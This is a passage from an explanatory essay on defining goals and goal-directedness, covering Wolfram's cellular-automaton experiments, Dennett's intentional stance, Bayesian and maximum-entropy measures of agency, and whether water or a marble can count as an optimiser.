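In another example, the complexity comes entirely from the search. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), lets each cell follow either rule 4 or rule 146 at each step, and uses mutations to choose between them. The goal is again to survive for exactly 50 steps. Under rule 4 a lone black cell stays black forever, and under rule 146 it turns white, so an easy solution is to use rule 4 everywhere except for one use of rule 146 at the right moment. The mutations normally miss this solution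 and produce complicated patterns that happen to die after exactly 50 steps. The disorder in a successful system can therefore reflect how the search works more than what the goal requires.

### Winning against other programs

So far the targets have been fixed, but a chess program's goal also involves an opponent. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) studies repeated games such as matching pennies, in which one player scores if the two choices match and the other scores if they differ. Each program computes its next choice from its opponent's earlier ones.

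He began with *finite-state machines*, programs that have a few internal states and no other memory. When all 956 distinct three-state machines played each other, he found no strong correlation between a machine's average score and the compressed size of its behaviour. Irreducibility can't explain who wins these games, because all of them are reducible. Two three-state machines have only nine joint states, so their play must soon repeat.

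Wolfram had cellular automata play more complicated games, testing 19,683 three-colour rules against 16 simpler ones. The highest scorers tended to behave simply, while the rules with the most complicated behaviour had average scores near zero. When he evolved an automaton to beat a particular opponent, the early improvements were somewhat complicated, but the final solution was fairly simple.

Two simple players can also produce a complicated game. The automata that Wolfram numbers 6 and 7 in this set each behave simply on their own, but the game between them has no visible pattern, and after 500 steps it isn't clear which will win. If this game is irreducible, its irreducibility is a property of the pair. It would be strange to say that each player acquires a goal when the game starts and loses it when the game ends.

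### Is the disorder really irreducible?

Most of Wolfram's evidence is the patterns' appearance and compressed sizes, and neither measures how long the patterns take to predict. He assumes that the disordered patches are irreducible, which is plausible for some of them.

A pattern that dies out after 50 steps can't be irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, however, because a short table can list the first 50 rows and state that all later ones are blank. The same is true of any pattern that eventually repeats. So although the best examples of "irreducible" solutions to the survival task look messy, they are reducible by this definition.

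Compressed size also depends on which regularities a compressor can detect, and Wolfram accepts that no method is best for everything. *The program is still there* (2026) describes a search for programs that generate the centre columns of the 256 two-colour rules, using the first 500 steps of each column. For 244 rules, including rule 30, the search found a program that both compresses the column and correctly predicts terms held back from the search. An ordinary compressor would barely shorten rule 30's column. However, the program found for rule 30 may take as long to run as rule 30 itself.

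Compressed size can also understate how hard a pattern is to predict. A large, regular pattern will have a tiny compressed size even if it contains one cell whose colour is very hard to work out. Still, a pattern full of repeated motifs probably allows more shortcuts than one without them, so the fall in compressed size is reasonable evidence that selection makes these automata more predictable.

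### Who decides what counts as success?

Wolfram argues that a purpose needs an observer, because there has to be some way of telling whether a system has achieved it. Observers like us can do only a limited amount of computation, so he concludes that purposes have to be computationally simple. In biology, the test is roughly whether an organism reproduces well in its environment. Wolfram thinks evolution works only because this test is so coarse, since mutations would rarely produce an organism that passed a very complicated one.

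The argument conflates being simple to check with being simple to describe. A random row of 101 colours has no short description, and almost certainly no rule produces it. But anyone with a copy of the row can check an automaton's output against it in 101 comparisons. A limited observer can therefore check a goal that selection has practically no chance of reaching. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that selection tends to succeed when a goal has a short description.

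"Purpose" in these experiments also means only a selection criterion. Wolfram chose the three blocks, and the automaton would behave the same way if someone had found its rule by accident. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) adapts Wolfram's survival task to groups of automata and scores each group by either its members' total lifetime or the longest individual lifetime. Nothing about the automata makes either score the correct one. Natural selection has no experimenter, so for organisms the criterion is closer to a biological function than to a designer's purpose.

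In both cases, the criterion exists before selection starts, and how much disorder survives depends partly on how strict the criterion is. This makes it hard to use the experiments to derive purpose from irreducibility. Wolfram expects that an arbitrarily chosen rule with irreducible behaviour won't achieve any simple purpose we can identify.

### Trained neural networks

Training a neural network is also a kind of selection. It changes the network's many adjustable numbers little by little until the outputs score well on examples. Wolfram's essays seem inconsistent about what this produces. In 2024, he wrote that machine learning doesn't build structured mechanisms, and compared it to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks that fit. In 2025, he found mechanisms in most automata that had adapted to a goal. In July 2026, he again wrote that a trained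 network almost never contains an understandable mechanism.

The difference may come from how exact the goals are. Wolfram says that in most successful uses of machine learning, many different programs do more or less the right thing, and that it is easier to find a computation that roughly fits a goal than one that fits exactly. His automata kept the most disorder when their goals were loose, so we might expect the same of networks. But he based his conclusions about networks on very small models, and large language models could be different.

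Researchers who study the inside of large models have had mixed results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by dividing it into parts and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

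These decisions are only weak evidence that networks are irreducible, because Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate cases where models have misbehaved.

Partial explanations are also possible. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. For each layer, the tool uses a single linear map, which multiplies the layer's internal values by fixed weights and adds the results. In early tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier tools. This fits Wolfram's picture of identifiable mechanisms surrounded by something harder to explain, but it doesn't show whether the rest is irreducible or just very large. The rest could have no short description and still be quick to predict, like a stored record of coin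 tosses.

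## Can a goal be identified by how well it predicts behaviour?

The main alternative to defining goals by irreducibility is to define them by how well they predict behaviour. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps us predict what it does. For example, we can predict that a trained chess network will move its queen out of danger without understanding how the network works internally. A thermostat's reliability would also count in favour of its having a goal.

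The philosopher Daniel Dennett did the most to develop this idea. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* skips those details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The design stance wouldn't help if the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, because it might no longer work as designed.

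We take the *intentional stance* towards a thing when we work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. We could instead give a physical account of a chess computer, but Dennett's paper *Intentional Systems* describes this as "pointless and herculean" work. The intentional stance rarely lets us predict the exact move, but it can narrow the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

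The stance seems to fit anything, though. Dennett says that we could treat the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. He excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new by treating it this way. We already knew that it wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

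### The Martians on Wall Street

Robert Nozick raised an objection by imagining Martians who know physics so well that they can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to us than an engineer would to a thermostat. If having a goal means that an observer finds it useful to assume one, we seem to have goals only for observers as limited as ourselves.

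Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But they would not see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and that the market would have responded in much the same way.

He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone and says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The human overhears this and predicts that a car will soon bring two people and a bottle to the house. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracing the car's whole journey, including each time it slows down and avoids a collision, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

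This shows that someone could know every movement without knowing which differences between movements matter. But a Martian might still ask why grouping the movements is more than a convenience for slow thinkers, so Dennett needs a test for real patterns that doesn't depend on convenience.

### Shorter than a list of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes his test for whether a pattern is real from information theory. He prints pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars, but a program has changed some of the dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than this list, whether or not anybody can find it.

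Noise reduces the saving. If nine dots are wrong, a message can describe the bars briefly and then give the position of each wrong dot in ten bits, which adds 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing their positions this way takes 2,250 bits, but the most efficient code takes only about 730, so there is still a pattern. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code saves anything on average.

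A real pattern need not be a goal or quick to compute. A long stretch of rule 30's centre column counts as a real pattern because its description is much shorter than the stretch itself. Dennett makes the same point about the random-number generators in ordinary computers.

Dennett takes his example of a pattern that involves a goal from the Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. The Game of Life can contain a universal computer, so it can run a program that plays chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would cover about 10¹³ cells, and that a screen showing it would be 3 kilometres wide.

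Someone who can read the chess position from the cells can predict what will happen by working out White's best move. Dennett compares this with updating a few trillion cells a few hundred thousand times, which would take roughly 30 years at a billion cell updates a second.

He calls this saving compression, but his test measures the length of a description, which doesn't change here. The starting grid and the rule of the Game of Life determine everything that follows, so a physical description of the rest of the game needs no additional bits. Asking about White's best move only makes the prediction faster. Irreducibility also concerns time, so whether it matters to goals depends on whether we identify goals by how much time they save or by how much they shorten a description.

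### Agent or device?

Dennett doesn't give a formula for comparing a prediction based on goals with one based on mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule, which tells an observer how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. They describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. If the observer initially thinks that the two are equally likely, then after watching some behaviour

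P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent hypothesis gave to that behaviour, and D is the probability that the device hypothesis gave to it. Each hypothesis is a weighted average over many possible agents or devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move according to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, so a device could follow any of 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, fixed rules. An agent takes the best route to one of the balloons. Both make errors some of the time.

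| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

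Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under the hypothesis, so lower is better. When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

Most of these results match what people would say, but some depend heavily on what the hypotheses include. Orseau and colleagues think we stop being tempted to say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls once we see that a simple rule about turning explains its path. However, avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they gave their agents, so the comparison couldn't have supported that description. Similarly, the agent hypothesis explains the change of balloon only because they let agents switch goals. Without switching, its score was 92.14, and the device hypothesis would have scored better.

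The random path also shows a weakness of the method. Guessing each of the 100 moves blindly would score 138.63, better than either hypothesis. The method still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares only those two hypotheses, even when both predict the path poorly.

### Food at one end of a corridor

For example, a system might start at the left end of a corridor six squares long, with food at the right end, and take five steps to the right. The agent hypothesis is that the system heads for the food but makes errors at some unknown rate. The device hypothesis is that it steps right with some fixed but unknown probability. If the observer initially treats every value of these unknowns as equally likely, both hypotheses give the five steps a probability of 1/6, so the observer can't tell from these steps whether the system is heading for the food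 or just steps right.

Now somebody moves the food to the left-hand end, and the system takes five steps back. All ten steps were towards the food, so the agent hypothesis gives them a probability of 1/11. The device hypothesis gives them a probability of 1/2,772, because five steps went in each direction. The odds are now 252 to 1 in favour of an agent.

Suppose instead that the device can detect where the food is and has a separate probability of stepping right for each food location. Each set of five steps then has a probability of 1/6, so all ten have a probability of 1/36. The odds in favour of an agent fall to 36 to 11, or about 3 to 1.

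The agent hypothesis still does better because the observer has to learn only one thing about an agent, that it heads for the food, but has to learn what a device does in each situation. With ten situations like these instead of two, the odds would be more than a million to one.

This is why Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". They contrast this with a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A description of its mechanism would be mostly a long list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win" is only a few words long.

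### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with chance, rather than with predictions based on a mechanism. It represents a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better outcomes. A system's *policy* gives the probability that the system will take each action in each situation.

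A utility function doesn't say how competent the system is, so they consider every level of success that a system could achieve. For each level, they find the policy that achieves it on average but is otherwise as random as possible. This is the *maximum-entropy* policy, and it avoids assuming anything more about the system. When there is only one decision, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to

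exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* is then

max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(action taken) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here p is the probability that the maximum-entropy policy assigns to the action the system takes, k is the number of actions available, Σ sums over the decisions, and E is the average over the system's behaviour.

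The paper's first example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. The mouse would score 0.69 if it always went to the cheese and 0 if it moved at random.

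A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because their measure reflects how unlikely a system's performance, good or bad, is to be an accident.

Suppose a system starts in the middle of a long corridor, with food five squares to its right, and takes five steps, each left or right. The utility is 1 if it finishes at the food and 0 otherwise. In this example, we can find the score by counting the sequences of steps that succeed. Only one of the 32 possible sequences does, so a system that always takes it scores log₂ 32, which is five bits. If the utility were 1 for finishing anywhere to the right of the start, 16 sequences would succeed, and the same five steps would score only one bit.

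Yudkowsky's optimisation power gives the same figures if every sequence is equally likely in the baseline. Neither measure depends on how much computation the system used to choose its steps.

### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without going over a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it up an extra square. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. For each goal size, they scored an optimal policy against the actual reward and against the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

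| Length of the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier. This makes sense, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to do it. But it doesn't explain why the score rises again between three squares and four. The 34.3 in the first row also looks too low. The network should be able to represent something close to the actual reward, so the best function should score about 37.8 or more. They do warn that their search can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower limit.

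The measure seems to penalise imperfect agents heavily. In another experiment, a policy that departed from the best action at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the actual reward, but 26.1 for the best function found. This is probably because a maximum-entropy policy makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, whereas the tested policy was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else.

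A system can also have a goal but do badly because it lacks ability. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), Everitt and colleagues therefore use controlled settings to estimate what a system can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports their main finding, that goal-directedness in large language models is measurably different from performance and generalises across tasks.

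### Some utility function fits any behaviour

Abel and colleagues point to the classical result that a utility function assigning zero to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, because it makes every action equally good. This seems to threaten all such measures, but the function always scores zero because its maximum-entropy policy chooses at random, and so predicts behaviour no better than chance.

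A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else is harder to deal with. With such a function, any sequence of steps gets a high score, as thirty coin tosses did with a ranking chosen after the fact.

Yudkowsky's solution was to penalise goals for their complexity. Orseau and colleagues similarly suggest a prior under which each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. However, the penalty depends on the language we use to describe goals, much as the purpose of a machine that prints π was easy to state only for someone who knew geometry.

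MacDermott and colleagues rely mainly on a different solution, defining utility over something other than the system's actions, such as its position. This helps only if the actions can't be worked out from that information. In the corridor, anyone who knows the system's position at each step can work out every move it made.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure is too permissive even without such contrived functions. In their example, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese. All its strategies are then equally good, so they argue that random wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. The measure gives the mouse a score of zero, which seems right for random wandering. They reply that zero is the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that none of them counts as goal-directed.

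The example does reveal a different problem, which is that the measure leaves out what the mouse believes. It depends on what the mouse's actions can achieve, so a mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there scores zero for getting cheese, though it is surely trying to find some. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance would predict the search from the mouse's false belief that there is cheese somewhere.

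### Which goal, and whose?

The experiment beside the cliff also shows how hard it is to tell which goal a system has. When the goal region was four squares long, the optimal policy always went for the nearest square. A utility function that rewarded only the squares it went for predicted the policy better than the actual reward did. Rajcic and Søgaard call this kind of problem *granularity*. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

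Means are also hard to tell from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also seem to have one for tomorrow. This helps researchers look for evidence of long-term goals, but a high score doesn't show that an outcome is the system's ultimate aim.

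A system can get almost any score, depending on which variables we choose. If we define utility over the system's actions themselves, it gets the maximum score whenever its situation fully determines those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A system with a strong goal can also get a misleadingly low score if the goal concerns something nobody thought to measure. The researchers conclude that the measure shows how much evidence of a goal the chosen variables provide, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there is no goal.

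Abel and colleagues add that an observer must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or part of the world. Similarly, we could count all of a neural network's layers as the agent, or only the last few. They call a set of such choices a *reference frame* and argue that agency exists only relative to one.

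Frame-dependence needn't make goals arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. They say their argument is purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work. They do suggest that we could choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains behaviour, which would be similar to Dennett's approach.

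Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong. We choose the two hypotheses about the corridor, but once they are fixed, the steps the system took give odds of 252 to 1, whoever does the calculation. Dennett similarly says in *True Believers* that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

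Dennett also accepts that two observers could predict someone's behaviour equally well by attributing different goals to them. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines that Brown and Jones both predict a woman called Ella successfully over many years, though they attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Brown may even predict that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she will order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

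Researchers still haven't settled the question. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses only a system's outward behaviour and accepts that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats finding precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem for mathematicians.

### Planners and lookup tables

Both formal methods score a system only on its behaviour, so a system that plans its moves and one that reads them from a table get the same score if they act alike. In the corridor, the table needs only two entries: step right if the food is on the right, and step left if it is on the left.

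Tables quickly become impractical, though. A grid of 40 squares, each with or without a wall, has about a trillion possible arrangements. A table would need at least one entry for each, but a short program can plan a route through any of them.

Dennett uses a similar argument to defend his view against the charge that it ignores what is inside a system. He imagines improving a thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each improvement requires more complicated machinery, so in practice we can infer a lot about what must be inside a system from behaviour rich enough to be worth predicting from beliefs and desires.

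This doesn't answer the objection in principle, because a large enough table would still count as having the goal. Anyone who thinks a system must represent or pursue a goal in a particular way internally will find that unacceptable.

Looking inside a system also has practical advantages. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different places. Understanding a network's algorithm might reveal goals that hold in new situations, though testing the system in changed surroundings might do so too. Rajcic and Søgaard describe how Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Such classifiers learn from examples already labelled as goal-directed, so they can't be used to decide what the label should mean. *A Behavioural and Representational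 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead looks inside language models for information relevant to a goal, without assuming a particular reward.

Neither method of identifying a goal takes into account how much computation produced the behaviour, which matters for irreducibility. A planner might need a million steps of computation to choose a move that a table gives in one, but if they make the same moves, both methods give the same result.

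### When prediction takes time

Irreducibility starts to matter when the observer's computing time is limited. An observer with unlimited time can judge hypotheses by length and accuracy alone. Orseau and colleagues note that such an observer can always redescribe an agent as a device by adding a fixed length to the description. The device's program just has to include instructions for working out what an agent with a given goal would do. If these instructions take 1,000 bits, the evidence favouring the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis can never exceed about 1,000 bits, however long the observer watches.

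An observer with limited time might also penalise slow hypotheses, say by one bit for each doubling of the running time. A mechanism that takes a billion steps to run would then get a penalty of about 30 bits, making it about a billion times less probable. If the mechanism is reducible, somebody may find a shortcut that removes most of this penalty, but an irreducible mechanism has no such shortcut. Irreducibility could therefore lead an observer with limited time to prefer the goal hypothesis when one with unlimited time would prefer the mechanism.

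Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that accounts for computing time or depends on the observer's own limitations. But they note that their agent hypothesis doesn't count the time spent planning. If the prior penalises only devices for computing time, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description.

A fairer comparison would also count the computation agents need for planning, but this could remove much of their advantage. To predict Stockfish's exact moves from the assumption that it wants to win, we would have to play as well as it does, so only less exact predictions, such as who will win, take little computation.

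Even Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life doesn't show that irreducibility makes goals useful. Predicting its play by asking for White's best move saves decades of updating cells. But running the same chess program on an ordinary computer and translating its moves back into patterns of cells would also save that work. So the goal hypothesis is useful here even though the grid's behaviour has a large shortcut.

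A definition based on prediction must also specify whose predictions count. If the predictions of limited observers count, irreducibility can affect whether a system has a goal, but then, as before, a storm loses its goals when forecasters get a faster computer. Dennett's reply to Nozick avoids this problem by treating the pattern as real even for Martians who can predict behaviour without it. On that view, people would still have goals even if every mechanism could be simulated instantly, so their goals can't depend on irreducibility.

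## Does water want to flow downhill?

We can predict a stream's course fairly well by assuming that it wants to get as low as it can. From the same assumption, we can predict that the water will take a ditch dug across the slope. But hardly anyone thinks that water has goals. A definition of goals, whether or not it relies on prediction, therefore has to exclude water or explain why we should accept the odd result that water has goals.

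### The case for including water

Rain that lands on any slope around a lake tends to end up in the lake. The water therefore meets the definition of an optimiser, like the marble in a bowl, with success measured by how low it gets.

Physics may seem to strengthen the case, because the principle of least action covers moving water as well as Wolfram's rolling ball. For an object moving under gravity,

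action = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

where m is the object's mass, v its speed, h its height, and g the strength of gravity, roughly 10 in metric units. Suppose someone throws a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. The ball rises 5 metres, and its action is about −33. If it had stayed at hand height for the two seconds, its action would have been 0. If it had followed a path of the same shape but twice as high, its action would also have been 0. The actual path has a lower action than any other, as though the ball had compared them all.

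This doesn't give the ball a destination, though. We had to specify where the ball starts and ends, and the principle only filled in the path between them. The principle also applies to a satellite that circles the Earth and never arrives anywhere. It doesn't explain why water settles at the bottom of a bowl either, because its simple form leaves out friction, and without friction the water would slosh from side to side forever. So the better argument for including water is that it ends up low from many starting points.

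### If water has wants, what doesn't?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the philosopher John Searle warns that "if water is mental, then everything is mental". He points out that we could describe water as trying to reach the bottom of a hill, ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance and calculating the size of the rocks, but we could equally say that a dropped stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth. Everything obeys the laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, as if it were following a rule or carrying out a plan.

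Searle finds this absurd. He concludes that talk of what water wants must be *as-if ascription*, which means saying that a system wants or believes something while denying that it literally does. When he says his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it lacks water, which would make him thirsty.

His argument works against very loose definitions. If regular behaviour were enough to count as wanting something, everything would have wants. But a stricter definition could apply to water and not to many other things, or to thermostats and not to water.

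Searle wouldn't accept any definition based on behaviour alone, because he thinks behaviour is irrelevant to whether a mental state exists. In his view, his own thirst is real because he consciously feels it. But we can ask whether a system has a goal, meaning an outcome that helps explain its behaviour, without asking whether it feels anything. Searle's example doesn't rule out a good answer to that question.

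### Finding a way round

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), suggests looking at what happens when something gets in the way. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round the edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another route. James says the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position explores until it finds the rim.

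We can try this test on water with four patches of ground in a row:

```
position    1    2    3    4
height      5    3    4    1
```

A trickle that starts at position 1 runs down to position 2 and stops because the ground is higher on both sides. A planner looking for the lowest ground compares whole routes, climbs to height 4, and reaches height 1. The rule "move to lower ground if it is next to you" explains everything the trickle does but not why the planner climbs.

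A steady stream would also get to height 1, since it would fill the hollow to height 4 and spill over, but the ground beyond the ridge doesn't affect where it spills. Suppose the hollow has one rim at height 4 leading to ground at height 3.5, and another at height 4.5 leading to ground at height 0. All the water would leave over the lower rim, while a planner looking for the lowest ground would climb the higher one.

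A trickle that gets stuck also doesn't prove that water isn't an optimiser, because optimisation methods can get stuck in the same way. *Gradient descent*, the basis of the usual methods for training neural networks, repeatedly changes a set of numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This is like walking downhill, and it can get stuck too. Wolfram Science notes that in a system of black and white squares, a simple procedure that always tries to go downhill almost always gets stuck. Adding randomness can free it, but the results depend heavily on how the randomness is added.

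Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². At each step, it subtracts a thousandth of the function's slope from its current estimate, x. It doesn't work from every first estimate, although Flint says any number will do. From 1 it reaches 1.414, as intended, but from −1 it reaches −1.414, and from 0 it stops at once because the slope there is zero. The program is still an optimisation algorithm, so getting stuck doesn't rule water out as an optimiser, though James's test requires more than optimisation.

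Some systems pass the test by simple means. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes Portia spiders, which make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments show that the spiders choose each movement by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they seem to scan the ground and plan a route. Okasha thinks it would be a mistake to explain the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires. That seems right about planning, but the spider may still have the goal of reaching its prey.

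James reports a more extreme case. If a researcher puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the researcher amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that this couldn't be mere machinery, because the right trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. But a machine can have a second response ready for when the first one fails, so how impressive a detour is depends on the range of obstacles the system can get around.

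### Correcting errors

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* takes a different approach. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt, during the Second World War, to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay helped to found cybernetics, which studied control in both machines and animals.

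In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow distinguish active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. They count active behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. This includes the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo but not that of a clock, which was made for a purpose but whose movement doesn't tend towards any final condition.

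They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the goal determines what the system does next. For example, a machine chasing a moving light turns left when the light is to its left. If the machine reacts too strongly, each correction can overshoot by more than the last. They compare this with patients who have a damaged cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

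This seems to exclude a stream, which doesn't power itself or measure how far it has to go, but the lake at the bottom is harder to exclude. Suppose rain raises the lake 8 centimetres above its usual level. More water then flows through the outlet, and the excess might fall to 4 centimetres after a day, 2 after two days and 1 after three. The size of the error determines the size of the correction, much as it does in the machine that chases the light. The requirement of active behaviour doesn't clearly rule out the lake either, because Rosenblueth and colleagues allow an active object to store energy that came from elsewhere. Water in a mountain lake stores energy it gained when the sun's heat evaporated it from the sea.

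One difference is that the machine has a sensor, whereas in the lake the extra water itself causes the extra flow. But Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately study only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not how it works inside, so they can't easily rely on this difference.

Later philosophers had similar trouble with a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. As Okasha recounts, Ernest Nagel said that a system with a goal can reach it by different routes and adjusts internally when disturbed. Nagel added a requirement to exclude outcomes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha finds this requirement obscure, and thinks that no version of the approach has excluded the marble while also identifying the right goals. Feedback alone also can't explain how a salmon can be heading for the stream where it hatched if that stream has dried up, because the stream can no longer send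 it a signal.

### A small target and a wide basin

Flint, however, includes the marble. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. If someone changed the estimate in his program from 1.3 to 3 in the middle of a run, the next step would lower it to 2.916, and later steps would bring it to 1.414.

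By this definition, a ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. It still reaches the bottom if somebody moves or pushes it, but not if somebody puts a barrier in its way or turns it into a cube. Flint then imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot could lift the ball over the barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand many more kinds of disturbance. On this view, the ball and the robot differ in degree.

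Flint's definition includes the ball but still excludes many systems, though Searle's argument might lead us to expect it to include everything. Flint excludes a table of moving billiard balls because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't count because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle cap doesn't count because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back water that is already outside.

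Air spreading evenly through an office is at best a very weak case of goal-directed behaviour, because the air can hardly fail to reach its target. Flint says much the same about the universe, which tends towards disorder because nearly all of its possible configurations are disordered.

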